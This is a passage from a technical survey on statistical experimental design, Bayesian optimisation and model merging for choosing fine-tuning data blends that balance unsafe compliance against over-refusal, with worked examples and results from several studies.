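The large difference in variance saved only a quarter to a third of the runs, and the saving in runs is the more useful figure for a developer. One likely reason the saving was not larger is that the average variance gives every part of the simplex equal weight, including blends dominated by tiny domains. The held-out blends were random mixtures, so they probably resembled the random training runs and lay where those runs were most informative. Rank correlations near 1 also leave little room for improvement.

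### What the simulation leaves out

Mao and Du generated the simulated models' losses from a quadratic, which favours a design built for quadratics. When the equation is right, runs at the edges of the mixture space are enough to predict the losses in the middle. Mao and Du repeated the simulation with a linear surface, and the planned designs still did better. But a linear surface is a special case of the quadratic, so this doesn't test what happens when the equation is wrong. A harder test would be to generate the losses from the LightGBM fit, which predicted the small models better, and check whether planned runs still had an advantage.

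Mao and Du also trained no new models. Most shares in the planned blends are 0, ½ or 1, whereas the real data come from RegMix runs spread over many small shares. The simulation therefore depends on the fitted surface being accurate at blends that few or none of the 512 models came close to, and on the noise being the same there. The prediction for pure Enron emails is a reason to doubt that the surface is accurate at such blends.

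For safety data, pure components and even splits are mostly the least realistic blends, although an even split of refusals and borderline-helpful answers worked well for Li and colleagues. Runs with such blends may provide little information about the shape of the response surface where a good blend is likely to be.

Mao and Du acknowledge most of these problems. They note that few public datasets vary the blend systematically, that new experiments at scale would take a lot of computing power, and that the saving depends on their fitted surface and shouldn't be read as universal. If some blends are infeasible or unusually expensive, they recommend restricting the region before computing the design, or using a criterion that accounts for the cost of each run.

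They also propose adding model size to the equation and using earlier results to choose later runs. They suggest other uses too, including instruction tuning, where the components would be examples from different kinds of tasks. That is close to the safety problem, but they haven't tried it.

### A test with new models

Baniecki and colleagues did train new models. They planned their runs for a linear equation with one coefficient per domain, and they capped each domain's share so that no text would repeat in the full-size run. To create a blend, their program shuffles the domains and fills each one to its cap until the shares add up to 100%. It then fills them in reverse order to make a second blend. With caps of 50% for refusals, 30% for borderline-helpful answers and 60% for general instructions, one order gives 50/30/20 and its reverse gives 10/30/60. These blends lie at the corners of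 the allowed region, where runs are needed to fit a linear equation.

For 24 web topics, they trained 512 small models on planned blends and another 512 on random ones. Every equation they tried fitted both sets well. They then divided the web text into 288 smaller domains and trained 1,024 models on each kind of blend. This time, a linear equation fitted the planned runs well, but no equation fitted to the random runs had a rank correlation above 0.39 on held-out runs. The random blends had to stay close to the natural proportions to stay within the caps, so the models differed too little for a good fit.

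The chosen blends led to better 1-billion-parameter models. With 288 domains, accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, was 61.5%, compared with 55.0% for Olmix's method, 54.7% for RegMix's and 54.1% for the natural proportions. For 4-billion-parameter models with 40 domains, the score on a programming test was 44.4%, compared with 30.4% for the best alternative.

Planned runs account for only part of the 6.5-point lead over Olmix's method on HellaSwag. Baniecki and colleagues also fitted their linear equation to the random runs, and the resulting model scored 59.7%, already 4.7 points ahead of Olmix's method. The design added the remaining 1.8 points, some of which could be due to chance because they trained only one model per blend.

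The results for 24 topics also show the danger of assuming a linear equation. The blend it predicted to be best scored 54.3% on HellaSwag, the same as the natural proportions. When the researchers assumed diminishing returns by replacing each share with its logarithm, the blend spread over more topics and scored 56.8%. They had to choose the logarithm themselves because the linear fit can't estimate curvature. With three components and no caps, their method would test only pure datasets, which makes it a poor choice for developing a safety blend.

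### Twelve runs for a safety blend

The theory is still useful for a developer with 12 runs and three components, especially for deciding which blends to repeat. The next table compares three designs for the smaller triangle left after setting lower limits, whose corners are blends such as 65% refusals, 5% borderline-helpful answers and 30% general instructions. The last two columns give the typical error, in percentage points, of a fitted quadratic's predictions over the triangle when the run error is 2.5 points. In the final column, the true surface has the same dip in the middle as the invented example for unsafe compliance, so the quadratic has the wrong form.

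| Design | Distinct blends | Error if the quadratic is right | Error with a dip in the middle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each lattice blend twice | 6 | 1.4 | 2.8 |
| Corners once, midpoints twice, centre three times | 7 | 1.3 | 1.7 |
| Corners, midpoints and axial blends once, centre three times | 10 | 1.5 | 1.7 |

The designs hardly differ if the quadratic is right, but the lattice does much worse if the quadratic is wrong in this way, because it has no runs inside the triangle. The last design seems the best choice for a first experiment. It is about 0.1 points less precise than the second design, but it tests ten different blends instead of seven, which makes a wrong equation easier to detect. Its main weakness is that it repeats only the centre, so it estimates the run error only roughly and doesn't show whether the error is larger elsewhere.

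If upper limits make the region irregular, the developer should use software to generate an I-optimal design. *A Sphericity Filter for Space-Filling Designs in Noisy Experiments* (Karl, 2026) shows a problem with *A-optimality*, which minimises the sum of the coefficients' variances. When the equation uses actual shares, the coefficient for refusals is the predicted response for a dataset of 100% refusals, which may be far outside the region. An A-optimal design can therefore use runs to make that irrelevant prediction more precise. Across seven restricted mixture settings, A-optimal designs had 1.3 to 3.4 times the average prediction variance of I-optimal ones. The I-criterion avoids this problem because it ranks designs the same way whether the equation uses actual shares or pseudo-components.

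Karl also describes an argument from work on drug formulations for spreading runs through the interior. Formulations at the boundary may fail completely, so putting too many runs there risks losing them. Similarly, a blend with almost no refusals might produce a model so unsafe that its result adds little. But in one of the drug studies, follow-up runs suggested that the initial evenly spread design had provided too little information about an important interaction. With safety data, such a design could miss how well refusals and borderline-helpful answers work together, so it makes sense to keep some runs at the midpoints as well as the centre.

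## Choosing each run from the results so far

A developer who plans twelve runs in advance can't use the early results to choose the later runs. If the first six show that blends with few refusals perform badly, the developer will learn very little from more runs on similar blends. The developer can instead run a few blends, fit an equation to the results and use it to choose the next blends. Statisticians have worked this way since the 1950s. Machine-learning researchers have automated the process as Bayesian optimisation, and several groups have recently tried it on fine-tuning data.

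### Adding runs to a first design

The classical approach starts with a small design, such as the six lattice blends, the centre and a few repeats. The developer fits a quadratic, tests it for lack of fit and then decides what to run next.

If the quadratic passes, more runs can make it more precise. *Augmenting* a design means keeping the old runs and choosing new ones to complement them. One new run at blend $x$ changes the information matrix from $M$ to $M+f(x)f(x)^\top$, and the determinant becomes

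$$\det\big(M+f(x)f(x)^\top\big)=\det M\,\big(1+f(x)^\top M^{-1}f(x)\big).$$

The last term is the variance of the current prediction at $x$, in units of $\sigma^2$. The determinant is therefore largest when the developer next runs the blend whose prediction is least certain. On the six-point lattice, the least certain predictions are at the blends already tested, so the D-criterion selects a repeat of one of them, whereas the I-criterion selects the centre.

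If the quadratic doesn't fit the results, neither criterion is much help, because both depend on that equation being right. It makes more sense to list the equations that could replace it and run a blend where their predictions differ.

In 1951, George Box and K. B. Wilson of the chemical company ICI described another way to use early results. They fitted a flat surface to the results of a small design around the current settings, then moved the settings in the direction of fastest improvement on that surface until the results stopped improving. They fitted a curved surface only after that.

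The changes in a mixture's shares must sum to zero, so subtracting the average coefficient from each coefficient gives the direction of steepest change. Suppose a flat surface for over-refusal has coefficients of 30 for refusals, 10 for borderline-helpful answers and 20 for general instructions. The differences from the average are 10, −10 and 0, so the fastest way to reduce over-refusal is to replace refusals with borderline-helpful answers and keep the general share fixed. Replacing 5% of the dataset this way lowers the predicted over-refusal by $0.05\times(30-10)=1$ point. That change is too small to detect with a run error of 2.5 points, so the steps have to be much larger.

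The Manacá team moved from v2 to v4 in a similar way, using judgement instead of an equation. With three components, a lattice already covers the whole triangle, so moving step by step toward a better blend is rarely necessary. It is more useful when there are many components or when the best blend lies outside the initial limits.

### Gaussian processes

Bayesian optimisation replaces the polynomial with a *Gaussian process*, a probabilistic model that gives every blend an estimate and a standard deviation. Its main assumption is that similar blends give similar results. The usual way to express this is a *kernel*, which sets the covariance between the responses at two blends:

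$$k(x,x')=\tau^2\exp\!\Big(-\frac{\lVert x-x'\rVert^2}{2\ell^2}\Big).$$

Here $\tau$ is the standard deviation of the response before any runs, and the *length-scale* $\ell$ controls how quickly the similarity fades with distance.

Suppose the model expects a response of $m$ everywhere, and the first run, at $x_1$, gives $y_1$. The estimate at another blend becomes

$$\mu(x)=m+\frac{k(x,x_1)}{\tau^2+\sigma^2}\,(y_1-m).$$

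The surprise, $y_1-m$, moves the estimate a lot near $x_1$ and hardly at all far away. Noisier runs move it less. For several runs, the formula becomes

$$\mu(x)=m+k_x^\top(K+\sigma^2I)^{-1}(y-m),$$

$$s^2(x)=\tau^2-k_x^\top(K+\sigma^2I)^{-1}k_x,$$

where $K$ contains the covariances between the tested blends, and $k_x$ those between $x$ and each tested blend. The standard deviation $s(x)$ depends on where the runs are, but not on their results. A developer who only wanted to reduce uncertainty, and knew $\ell$, $\tau$ and $\sigma$, could therefore plan every run in advance. Waiting for results helps because they show which regions are worth exploring.

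An *acquisition rule* turns the estimates into a choice of the next run. *Expected improvement* is the average amount by which a blend would beat the best result so far, counting a worse result as zero. If lower is better and the best result is $y^*$,

$$\text{EI}(x)=(y^*-\mu)\,\Phi(u)+s\,\varphi(u),\qquad u=\frac{y^*-\mu}{s},$$

where $\Phi$ and $\varphi$ are the cumulative distribution and density of the standard normal distribution. A blend can score well because its estimate is good or because it is very uncertain.

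### One update in numbers

The safety experiment by Li and colleagues had two components, harmful requests with safe answers and harmless requests that sound harmful. To get a single response, take the average of unsafe compliance and over-refusal, here called the failure rate. It was 22.8% with no harmful requests, 16.1% for the even split and 29.3% with only harmful ones. (Few developers would weigh the two errors equally, but it keeps the example simple.)

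Suppose only the two pure datasets have results. Let $m=26\%$, $\tau=8$ points and $\ell=0.3$, with distance measured as the difference in the share of harmful requests. If each rate has an independent run error of 2.5 points, the average of the two rates has an error of $2.5/\sqrt2$, or 1.8 points. The table shows the estimates and their standard deviations before and after adding the even split.

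| Harmful requests | Estimate before | EI before | Estimate after | EI after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 22.9 ± 1.7 | 0.6 | 22.8 ± 1.7 | 0.0 |
| 25% | 23.9 ± 5.8 | 1.8 | 18.3 ± 3.8 | 0.6 |
| 35% | 24.7 ± 6.9 | 1.9 | 16.8 ± 3.2 | 0.9 |
| 50% | 26.0 ± 7.5 | 1.6 | 16.6 ± 1.7 | 0.5 |
| 75% | 28.1 ± 5.8 | 0.6 | 22.4 ± 3.8 | 0.1 |
| 100% | 29.1 ± 1.7 | 0.0 | 29.0 ± 1.7 | 0.0 |

The good result at 50% lowers the estimates on both sides of it. The lowest estimate is now 16.3%, at 44% harmful requests, but expected improvement is highest at about 36%, where the estimate is almost as low and much less certain. A quadratic through the same three results has its minimum at 42%. With so few runs, the developer would choose nearly the same proportion for the next run with either method.

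Unlike trial and error, expected improvement also helps us decide when to stop. The best available run has an expected gain of 0.9 points, only half the error of a single run. That run may still be worth trying for a model that takes one GPU-hour to train.

These numbers depend on the assumed length-scale. Doubling it to 0.6 cuts the standard deviation at 25% from 3.8 points to 1.6, even though no one has tested that blend. Software normally estimates the length-scale from the results, but three runs contain almost no information about it. A Gaussian process removes the need to choose a polynomial, but with a dozen runs it still relies heavily on assumptions.

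Other acquisition rules balance the estimate and the uncertainty differently. The *lower confidence bound* picks the blend with the smallest $\mu-\beta s$, so a larger $\beta$ means more exploration. In the example, it picks a blend with about 39% harmful requests when $\beta=0.5$ and about 31% when $\beta=2$. *Thompson sampling* draws a random surface from the Gaussian process and runs the blend that is best on that surface. *Noisy expected improvement* allows for the chance that the best result so far was lucky.

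### BoLT: two hundred runs on an emulator

Chew, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *BoLT*, compared many such rules on fine-tuning blends. The components were three Tülu 3 datasets, for instruction following, mathematics and code. Training had two stages of up to 5 million tokens, and each stage could use a different blend. They fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on many blends, then trained a neural network on 5,931 observations to predict the scores. Search methods could query this *emulator* almost instantly instead of training a model.

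On 788 observations that the emulator had not seen, its accuracy was moderate:

| Test | Rank correlation | Variation explained | Noise between repeats |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval (instruction following) | 0.76 | 64% | 1.3 points |
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 0.84 | 66% | 2.7 points |
| MBPP+ (code) | 0.76 | 64% | 1.0 point |

Among the best quarter of the blends, the average rank correlation fell to about 0.45. The emulator can therefore separate good blends from bad ones, but it ranks the good ones much less reliably, and a search needs that ranking in its later stages.

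Each method began with 10 observations and then chose 200 more, and the researchers repeated every search ten times. No method did best in every setting. When the goal was the average of the three scores, Thompson sampling did best, and noisy expected improvement and knowledge gradient also did well. A different rule did well when the noise in the mathematics score varied between blends. When the three scores were separate goals, an evolutionary algorithm led for the first 100 rounds, but it tested 50 blends per round while the others tested one.

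A team with several GPUs can run several blends at once instead of waiting for each result. Choosing 5 or 10 blends at a time usually worked about as well as choosing one at a time, with the same total of 200. Of the rules tested this way, only GIBBON did clearly worse. With 10 blends at a time, 200 runs take 20 rounds instead of 200.

Chew and colleagues also trained real models, in searches of 50 runs with five seeds per method. From about the twentieth run on, noisy expected improvement ranked first, followed by a confidence bound with $\beta=2$, Thompson sampling and random search. The emulator gave the same order over 50 runs, which is good evidence that its broad conclusions hold for real training. The best rule depends on the budget, since Thompson sampling ranked first after 200 runs but third after 50.

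Random search coming last is more believable than the exact order of the other three methods, because real runs provide only noisy scores. If 50 blends were equally good and the average score had a standard deviation of 1.1 points, the best-looking blend would appear about 2.6 points better than it was. To test how much this affects rankings, the researchers used a related emulator for training settings. They split ten seeds into two groups of five and ranked the methods in each group by their best observed scores. The two rankings had a correlation of only 0.5.

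None of these objectives measures safety. The three scores mostly improve with more relevant data, whereas refusals can improve one measured response and worsen another. The benchmark did show a clear trade-off between instruction following and mathematics, so it partly resembles the safety problem.

The baselines for blends were random search and the evolutionary algorithm. A classical mixture design would have been easy to add, because a seven-blend centroid design for each stage, with every combination tested, takes 49 runs, almost exactly the budget of the real-training check. Random search is a weak baseline for a method meant to choose informative runs, so beating it doesn't show that Bayesian optimisation would beat a planned design.

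### ADMIRE-BayesOpt: seventeen instruction datasets

A developer with many components has more to gain from a search. In *ADMIRE-BayesOpt*, Chen, Ouyang and colleagues (2025) used all 17 datasets in the Tülu 3 fine-tuning collection, which includes safety data. They drew 256 random blends centred on the proportions the Tülu team chose by hand. They then trained Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 billion, 3 billion and 7 billion parameters on 256, 128 and 76 blends respectively, using 200,000 examples of each blend. The 460 runs took 13,119 GPU-hours, and the results are public.

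To test a search method, they let it look up these results one at a time and counted each lookup as a new run. They then compared how soon each method recommended the best blend for the 7-billion-parameter model. The main competing method was a version of RegMix that fits a linear equation to randomly chosen runs.

| Runs available to the search | Speed-up over RegMix, all tests |
|---|---|
| 7-billion models only | 2 times |
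| 0.5-billion models only | 19 times |

The 19-fold figure seems less reliable than the twofold one. On the Tülu team's own development tests, the speed-up from small models was only 2 to 2.25 times, but on unseen tests it was 17.5 times. The time needed to find the best blend can vary a lot when several blends have nearly the same score. Search on the smallest models ended with a blend that scored 59.19 on the 7-billion-parameter model, while search on the 7-billion-parameter models reached 59.35. A method could therefore take many times longer to find the best blend because of a difference in score that few developers would care about.

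The result is also limited evidence about choosing new blends, because the search for the 7-billion-parameter model had to recommend one of 76 existing candidates. Even testing them in random order would find the best after 38 or 39 runs on average. In addition, the linear equation is a weaker baseline than the decision trees that performed best in RegMix, and much weaker than a quadratic where two kinds of data interact.

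In the same results, the blend with the best average score was near the bottom on HumanEval, a programming test, and the blend with the worst average beat it on several tests. Chen and colleagues suggest that researchers who care about particular tests, such as safety, may need a more robust target than the mean. The problem is worse with a search than with a fixed design, because a search concentrates its later runs where the average is high.

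### Choosing the model size as well

*Multi-fidelity* Bayesian optimisation chooses how large a run to make as well as which blend to test. A small model gives a less relevant result but takes less compute, so the acquisition rule divides the expected benefit by the cost:

$$\text{score}(x,m,z)=\frac{\text{EI}(x,m,z)}{c(m,z)},$$

where $m$ is now the number of parameters, $z$ the number of training steps and $c$ the cost. This is the rule used by Yen, Siah and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixture Optimization*. They trained 472 models with 20 million to 1 billion parameters on random blends of five text sources, then built an emulator from the results.

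Runs on somewhat smaller models greatly improved predictions for a larger one. A neural network trained on half of the 1-billion-parameter runs explained 68% of the variation in one of the losses for the other half. Adding the 700-million-parameter runs raised this to 92%, and adding runs on all the smaller models made little further difference. For the same compute, 32 runs stopped at 85 steps also gave better predictions than 16 runs of 196 steps.

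On the emulator, the search found the best blend 2.6 to 3.3 times faster than random search and Hyperband, which stops unpromising runs early. But both baselines had to train every model at full size, so some of the speedup comes from access to small models. The experiment does not separate this effect from the benefit of choosing each run from earlier results, and a planned design on small models might have been just as fast.

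*ADMIRE-BayesOpt* provides a better comparison because its ordinary and multi-fidelity searches used the same kernel for blends. On the Tülu data, the multi-fidelity version needed 5,652 minutes of training time to find the best candidate. The ordinary version took 2.2 times as long, and the other methods took 4.4 times as long. The multi-fidelity version used almost only the smallest models at first and moved to larger ones later. A safety team could do the same with models of 1.7 and 8 billion parameters if both refuse in similar ways.

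### DUET: ten rounds of fine-tuning

In *DUET*, Chen, Lau and colleagues (2025) used a budget closer to a small team's. They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B Instruct on 10,000 examples from up to nine datasets, and each run took about an hour on one GPU. The search ran for ten rounds to improve the final score on the target test, using only that score as feedback. Within each dataset, the method favoured examples with high influence scores, which estimate how much an example helps the model.

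For one search, they list the blend and score for every round. The target was TruthfulQA, a test of whether a model repeats common misconceptions, and TruthfulQA training data was one of the nine components.

| Round | TruthfulQA share | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11% | 47 |
| 2 | 100% | 52 |
| 3 | 62% | 53 |
| 4 | 48% | 54 |
| 5 | 12% | 48 |
| 6 | 71% | 57 |
| 7 | 50% | 51 |
| 8 | 0% | 58 |
| 9 | 84% | 60 |
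| 10 | 0% | 40 |

The two best scores came from almost opposite blends. Round 9 used mostly data for TruthfulQA, while round 8 used none and took 80% of its data from CommonsenseQA, a dataset of everyday reasoning questions. Either the response surface has several peaks or some of the scores were high by chance. A developer would have to repeat both blends to find out, since the list contains no repeats. Exploration can also lead to poor blends, as in round 10, which used 90% school mathematics and got the worst score.

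The method scored 59.8 on TruthfulQA, compared with 52.8 for multi-fidelity Bayesian optimisation and 49.3 for a random selection of examples. The random baseline trained on one random subset and did not search over blends, so the study shows higher accuracy but does not establish that the method saves runs. The search may also have learned from more than ten runs. The main text describes a warm start from 50 random blends, while the appendix listing the rounds describes a start from equal shares.

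Part of the gain came from choosing which examples to use, so, as in *DataRx*, the proportions were not the only thing worth optimising. With all the model's weights trained, the search scored 60.1 without influence scores and 64.3 with them. A method that selects examples by their gradients scored 51.7.

### Is the surface smooth?

An irregular surface would be one of the best reasons to use a model more flexible than a quadratic. Yen and colleagues argue that pretraining surfaces are irregular. They plot predicted loss on scientific papers against the blend and model size, and describe the surface as highly non-smooth, with points of very high curvature.

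But the surface in the plot comes from their neural network, not directly from training runs. The network uses ReLU units, so its output is made of flat pieces and bends only where they join, even if the true response is smooth. The plot is therefore weak evidence about the real models.

Direct measurements of fine-tuned models suggest a simpler shape. *Rethinking Bayesian Optimization for Co-optimizing LLM Training Configurations* (Chen, Leong and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned Llama 3 8B Instruct on varying blends and averaged five trials of each. Accuracy on school mathematics changed fairly smoothly with the blend. The averaging matters because single runs can make a smooth surface look very rough.

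Refusal rates may still jump, as Bianchi and colleagues and Menezes and colleagues both ran too few repeats to rule that out. For now, it seems more reasonable to assume a smooth, strongly curved surface for a first safety experiment.

### When to plan and when to search

None of these five studies compares Bayesian optimisation with a classical mixture design, so the choice between them depends on indirect evidence and on what the developer needs.

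Time often decides the choice between a fixed design and a sequential search. If each run takes a day on one GPU and the team has 12 GPUs, a fixed design of 12 runs takes one day, while a search that chooses one blend at a time takes 12 days. A search in three batches of four takes three days. Twelve runs also leave little opportunity to learn from earlier results. In the real-training check by Chew and colleagues, the ranking of methods on blends settled only after about 20 runs.

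A fixed design also makes the results easier to explain. It covers the triangle evenly, so the developer can estimate separate surfaces for unsafe compliance and over-refusal and reuse them if priorities change. Suppose the team aims for unsafe compliance below 3%, and its managers later demand 1%. The developer can still use the surfaces to choose a blend, whereas a search that aimed for 3% will have placed most of its later runs around a blend that is no longer acceptable. Gaussian processes can also help explain results. *ADMIRE-BayesOpt* uses a separate length-scale for each dataset to estimate which datasets affect each test, and finds that mathematics data matters for mathematics tests. But this requires many more runs than a three-component safety blend would otherwise need.

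Bayesian optimisation becomes more attractive when the developer can do dozens of runs, has many components or wants to tune other settings at the same time. Chen, Leong and colleagues searched over nine datasets and ten dimensions of LoRA settings together. A quadratic in 19 variables would have about 200 coefficients, far more than their budget of 50 full runs could estimate. Bayesian optimisation also suits an irregular surface, because a Gaussian process can follow a local dip that a quadratic would smooth away, as long as some run lands near the dip.

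In practice the two approaches overlap, because a search needs some results before its model is useful. Chen and colleagues had enough compute for 50 full runs. They used 30 runs' worth on evenly spread blends and settings chosen in advance, and the rest on many short runs. Of the splits they tried, this one worked best.

A safety team could therefore start with the 12-run design from the previous section. If the quadratic fits and the best predicted blend is clearly better than its neighbours, the team has little reason to keep searching. If the quadratic doesn't fit, the team can fit a Gaussian process to the same 12 results and use it to choose the next four or five blends as a batch. The repeated runs at the centre also provide an estimate of the run error, which the team would otherwise have to guess.

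## Cheaper substitutes for training a model on every blend

Planned designs and Bayesian optimisation both require training a new model for every blend they test. Researchers have tried to avoid this by extrapolating from very small fine-tuning runs, by averaging the weights of a few trained models, and by letting the blend change during a single run. Most of them measured loss or general ability, so it is still uncertain how well these methods work for refusals.

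### Extrapolating from small fine-tuning runs

Li, Liu and Xing predict the validation loss on each domain from the amount of data in that domain and the amount in all the others:

$$L_i=C_i\big(N_i+k_i(N-N_i)^{\alpha_i}\big)^{-\beta_i}+E_i.$$

Here $N_i$ is the number of training tokens from domain $i$, and $N$ is the total. The term $k_i(N-N_i)^{\alpha_i}$ converts data from the other domains into an equivalent number of tokens from domain $i$. As the sum in the bracket grows, the loss falls towards $E_i$, and $\beta_i$ controls how fast.

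To fit the equation, the method starts with equal amounts of every domain, then changes one domain at a time to a third, a half, twice and three times its original amount. This takes $4K+1$ runs for $K$ domains, or 13 for three. That is one more than the 12-run design for a safety blend, so the method saves compute only because the runs are small. Each run on general instructions, mathematics and code used between 1.5 and 3.3 million tokens, and the fitted equation gave blends for 5, 20 and 200 million.

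They compared these choices with a grid of 21 blends in steps of one eighth, using four models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters and measuring perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token. On average, the chosen blend's perplexity was 0.66% higher than that of the best blend in the grid. The best blend also changed with the size of the dataset. The equation accounts for this change, unlike a polynomial fitted at one size. The chosen blends did worst with the smallest model, where perplexity on general instructions was 0.05 above the grid's best result for that domain at 5 million tokens and 0.21 above it at 200 million.

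The transfer term is harder to trust because the runs used to fit it can't determine $k_i$ and $\alpha_i$ separately. The five runs for each domain vary the amount of that domain and hold the others fixed, so $k_i(N-N_i)^{\alpha_i}$ is the same number in all five. Any $k_i$ and $\alpha_i$ that produce this number fit equally well, but different pairs predict different amounts of transfer at other blends and sizes. If the amounts are in tokens, the published coefficients for a 3-billion-parameter Llama model imply that 1.32 million tokens of mathematics and code helped only as much as about 340 tokens of general instructions. Transfer that small would make the equation almost a power law in each domain's own data, much like BiMix.

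It also assumes that all other data has the same effect and can do harm only by taking up space in the blend. Neither assumption seems right for refusals. Helpful answers to harmful-sounding requests probably raise the loss on refusals, and general instructions probably affect it much less.

Li, Liu and Xing also used the method to reweight six domains of the Tülu 3 collection, including safety. The table shows results with the original weights, then with theirs.

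| Model | Perplexity on safety data | Safety score | Perplexity on precise instructions | IFEval (following instructions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | 2.36 → 2.24 | 43.9 → 45.3 | 2.28 → 2.58 | 54.5 → 48.2 |
| Llama 70B | 2.21 → 2.23 | 47.4 → 52.7 | 2.17 → 2.06 | 65.3 → 51.2 |
| Qwen 32B | 2.43 → 2.24 | 53.5 → 56.1 | 2.28 → 2.05 | 57.7 → 61.3 |

Lower perplexity did not reliably mean better behaviour. With the 70-billion-parameter model, perplexity on precise instructions improved while the IFEval score fell by 14 points. The researchers suspect overfitting, because they had less of this data than their weights required and repeated examples. The safety score rose for all three models, but it is the average of a toxicity test and TruthfulQA, neither of which measures refusals.

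### Averaging trained models

*Model merging* combines several trained models by averaging their weights. A developer fine-tunes a separate copy of the same starting model on each component, then averages the copies in the proportions of the proposed blend:

$$\theta_{\text{merged}}=x_1\theta_1+x_2\theta_2+x_3\theta_3,\qquad x_1+x_2+x_3=1.$$

Here $\theta_1$ contains all the weights of the model trained on refusals, and so on. The merged model is used to approximate a model trained on the blend $(x_1,x_2,x_3)$. The three single-component models sit at the corners of the triangle, so three training runs are enough to approximate every blend inside it. Testing all 231 blends in steps of 5 percentage points would take those three runs and 231 evaluations.

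*MergeMix* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) explains why this can work. Suppose training takes $T$ small steps with learning rate $\eta$, and let $g_k$ be the gradient of the loss on component $k$ at the starting weights. To a first approximation, training on component $k$ alone moves the weights by $-\eta Tg_k$, and training on the blend moves them by $-\eta T\sum_kx_kg_k$, which is the average of the separate movements weighted by $x_k$.

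The approximation gets worse as the weights move further, because the gradients change along the way. If $H_k$ is the matrix of second derivatives of loss $k$, the next terms in the expansion differ. For two components, subtracting one expansion from the other gives

$$\theta_{\text{merged}}-\theta_{\text{blend}}\approx\frac{(\eta T)^2}{2}\,x_1x_2\,(H_1-H_2)(g_1-g_2).$$

The factor $x_1x_2$ is zero at the corners and largest at an even split. The error also tends to be larger when the two kinds of data move the weights in different directions, as refusals and helpful answers probably do. Merging may therefore be least accurate for the blends a safety team most wants to predict.

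#### Merge to Mix

In *Merge to Mix*, Tao, Vinken and colleagues (2025) tested a simple version in which each dataset is either included or left out, and the included models get equal weight. They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B Instruct on every combination of six datasets, mostly in Japanese, and compared each result with that of the corresponding merged model. The correlation between the two sets of results averaged 0.57 over nine language tasks, and 0.78 in a similar experiment on image classification. Measures of similarity between the training data and the task correlated with the language results at no more than 0.17.

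The method picked a combination of datasets for each task, and models trained on its picks scored 0.489 on average, compared with 0.403 for training on all six datasets and 0.512 for the best possible picks. But on six of the nine tasks, the merged model and the model trained on the chosen data have identical scores, as happens when the method picks a single dataset. Testing the six original models would have found those picks without any merging. On the other three tasks, training on the chosen combination beat training on all six datasets by less than 0.02 twice and scored 0.02 lower once.

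This is weak evidence for a safety blend, where the best choice is almost never a single component. Tao and colleagues suggest unequal weights as an extension but did not test them.

#### MergeMix and DeMix

Wang and colleagues merged models with unequal weights. They worked on mid-training, a stage between pretraining and fine-tuning, with mathematics, code, instruction data and web text as the components. They trained one model on each component for 5 billion tokens, evaluated 40 merged models and fitted LightGBM to the scores. To check the predictions, they trained 12 models on blends of the data. The rank correlation between predicted and actual scores was 0.92 overall, ranging from 0.72 for language understanding to 0.98 for knowledge.

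The search used 20 billion training tokens, while the team's manual tuning used 2 trillion. Its blend scored 58.4 on average, compared with 57.9 for the manual blend and 54.2 for sampling in proportion to the available data. Compared with manual tuning, merging mostly saved compute and improved the final model only slightly.

In a separate test with mathematics and code, the merged models' scores followed the same trend as those of models trained on real blends, but at a different level and with less fluctuation. A merged model can therefore help rank blends but can't show whether unsafe compliance will be below 3%. Wang and colleagues consider the smoother curves an advantage, since training noise causes some of the fluctuation. But if over-refusal really jumps at some share of refusals, merging might smooth out that jump too.

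In *Decouple Searching from Training*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) made a larger comparison for pretraining. Their method, DeMix, averages seven component models. As a reference, they trained 96 models with 1.7 billion parameters, each on 50 billion tokens of a random blend. They then compared merging with the usual approach of training many models on less data.

| Method | Training tokens in total | Rank correlation | Among the best quarter |
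|---|---|---|---|
| 112 models trained on 2 billion tokens each | 224 billion | 0.53 | 0.20 |
| 112 merged models | 212 billion | 0.81 | 0.59 |
| 112 models trained on 12 billion tokens each | 1,344 billion | 0.82 | 0.57 |

For the same compute, merging ranked the blends much better. But the correlation was only 0.59 among the best quarter of blends, so a developer would have to train real models to choose between the leading candidates. The final blend improved as the number of merged models rose from 56 to 224, then got worse at 448, possibly because the search had begun to fit noise.

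Half of the training data for each component model in DeMix was general text, so the models are not quite at the corners of the simplex. When Li, Zhao and colleagues removed the general text, the average correlation fell from 0.79 to 0.65. Their models' weights changed by only about 10% during training, and they expect merging to work only when such changes are small.

A safety team could likewise keep its corner models similar by training them on the corners of the smaller triangle left by its lower limits, such as 65/5/30, 5/65/30 and 5/5/90, instead of on pure datasets. Averaging those models in proportion to the pseudo-components $z_1$, $z_2$ and $z_3$ approximates a model trained on any blend inside the triangle. If the team uses LoRA, it should average the full change that each adapter makes to the model's weights, because an adapter stores this change as a product of two matrices,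 and averaging the matrices separately gives a different result.

### Whether averaging preserves refusals

The merging studies above did not test refusals. Corrado, Katz-Samuels and colleagues (2025) provide some related evidence in *AutoMixAlign*, where they used merging as a baseline for another method. They used DPO to train one copy of Zephyr 7B, an open model, on helpfulness preference data and another on harmlessness preference data, then averaged the two. AlpacaEval measures how often a judge model prefers a model's answers to those of GPT-4 Turbo, and ToxiGen tests whether a model produces toxic text.

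| Weight on the helpfulness model | IFEval | AlpacaEval | Non-toxic responses on ToxiGen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 29.0 | 6.7 | 100.0% |
| 25% | 36.8 | 8.5 | 99.99% |
| 50% | 39.4 | 12.2 | 99.96% |
| 75% | 44.0 | 15.7 | 78.2% |
| 100% | 42.5 | 17.6 | 36.1% |

As the harmlessness model's weight falls, the AlpacaEval score rises almost linearly, but the safety score stays near 100% until that weight drops below half. At 25% harmlessness, the merged model gave 78% non-toxic responses, compared with the 52% expected from a straight line between the two original models. Averaging therefore doesn't erase what the harmlessness model learned.

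The table doesn't show whether a merged model behaves like one trained on the corresponding blend, but Corrado and colleagues did train a model on data drawn equally from the two datasets. It was just as safe on ToxiGen as the even merge but scored 3.3 points higher on AlpacaEval and 4.8 higher on IFEval. Both safety scores are above 99.9%, so this comparison can't show how well merging predicts a blend's safety. ToxiGen measures toxicity, and a model that refuses every request would pass it. Merging could affect unsafe compliance and over-refusal quite differently from toxicity.

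A developer who runs the 12-run design can test merging with no extra training, because the design already includes the three corner models. Averaging these in the proportions of the centre, midpoint and axial blends gives seven merged models to compare with the models trained on the same blends. If merging ranks the blends in the same order as training does for both responses, it should be safe to use for other blends in the triangle.

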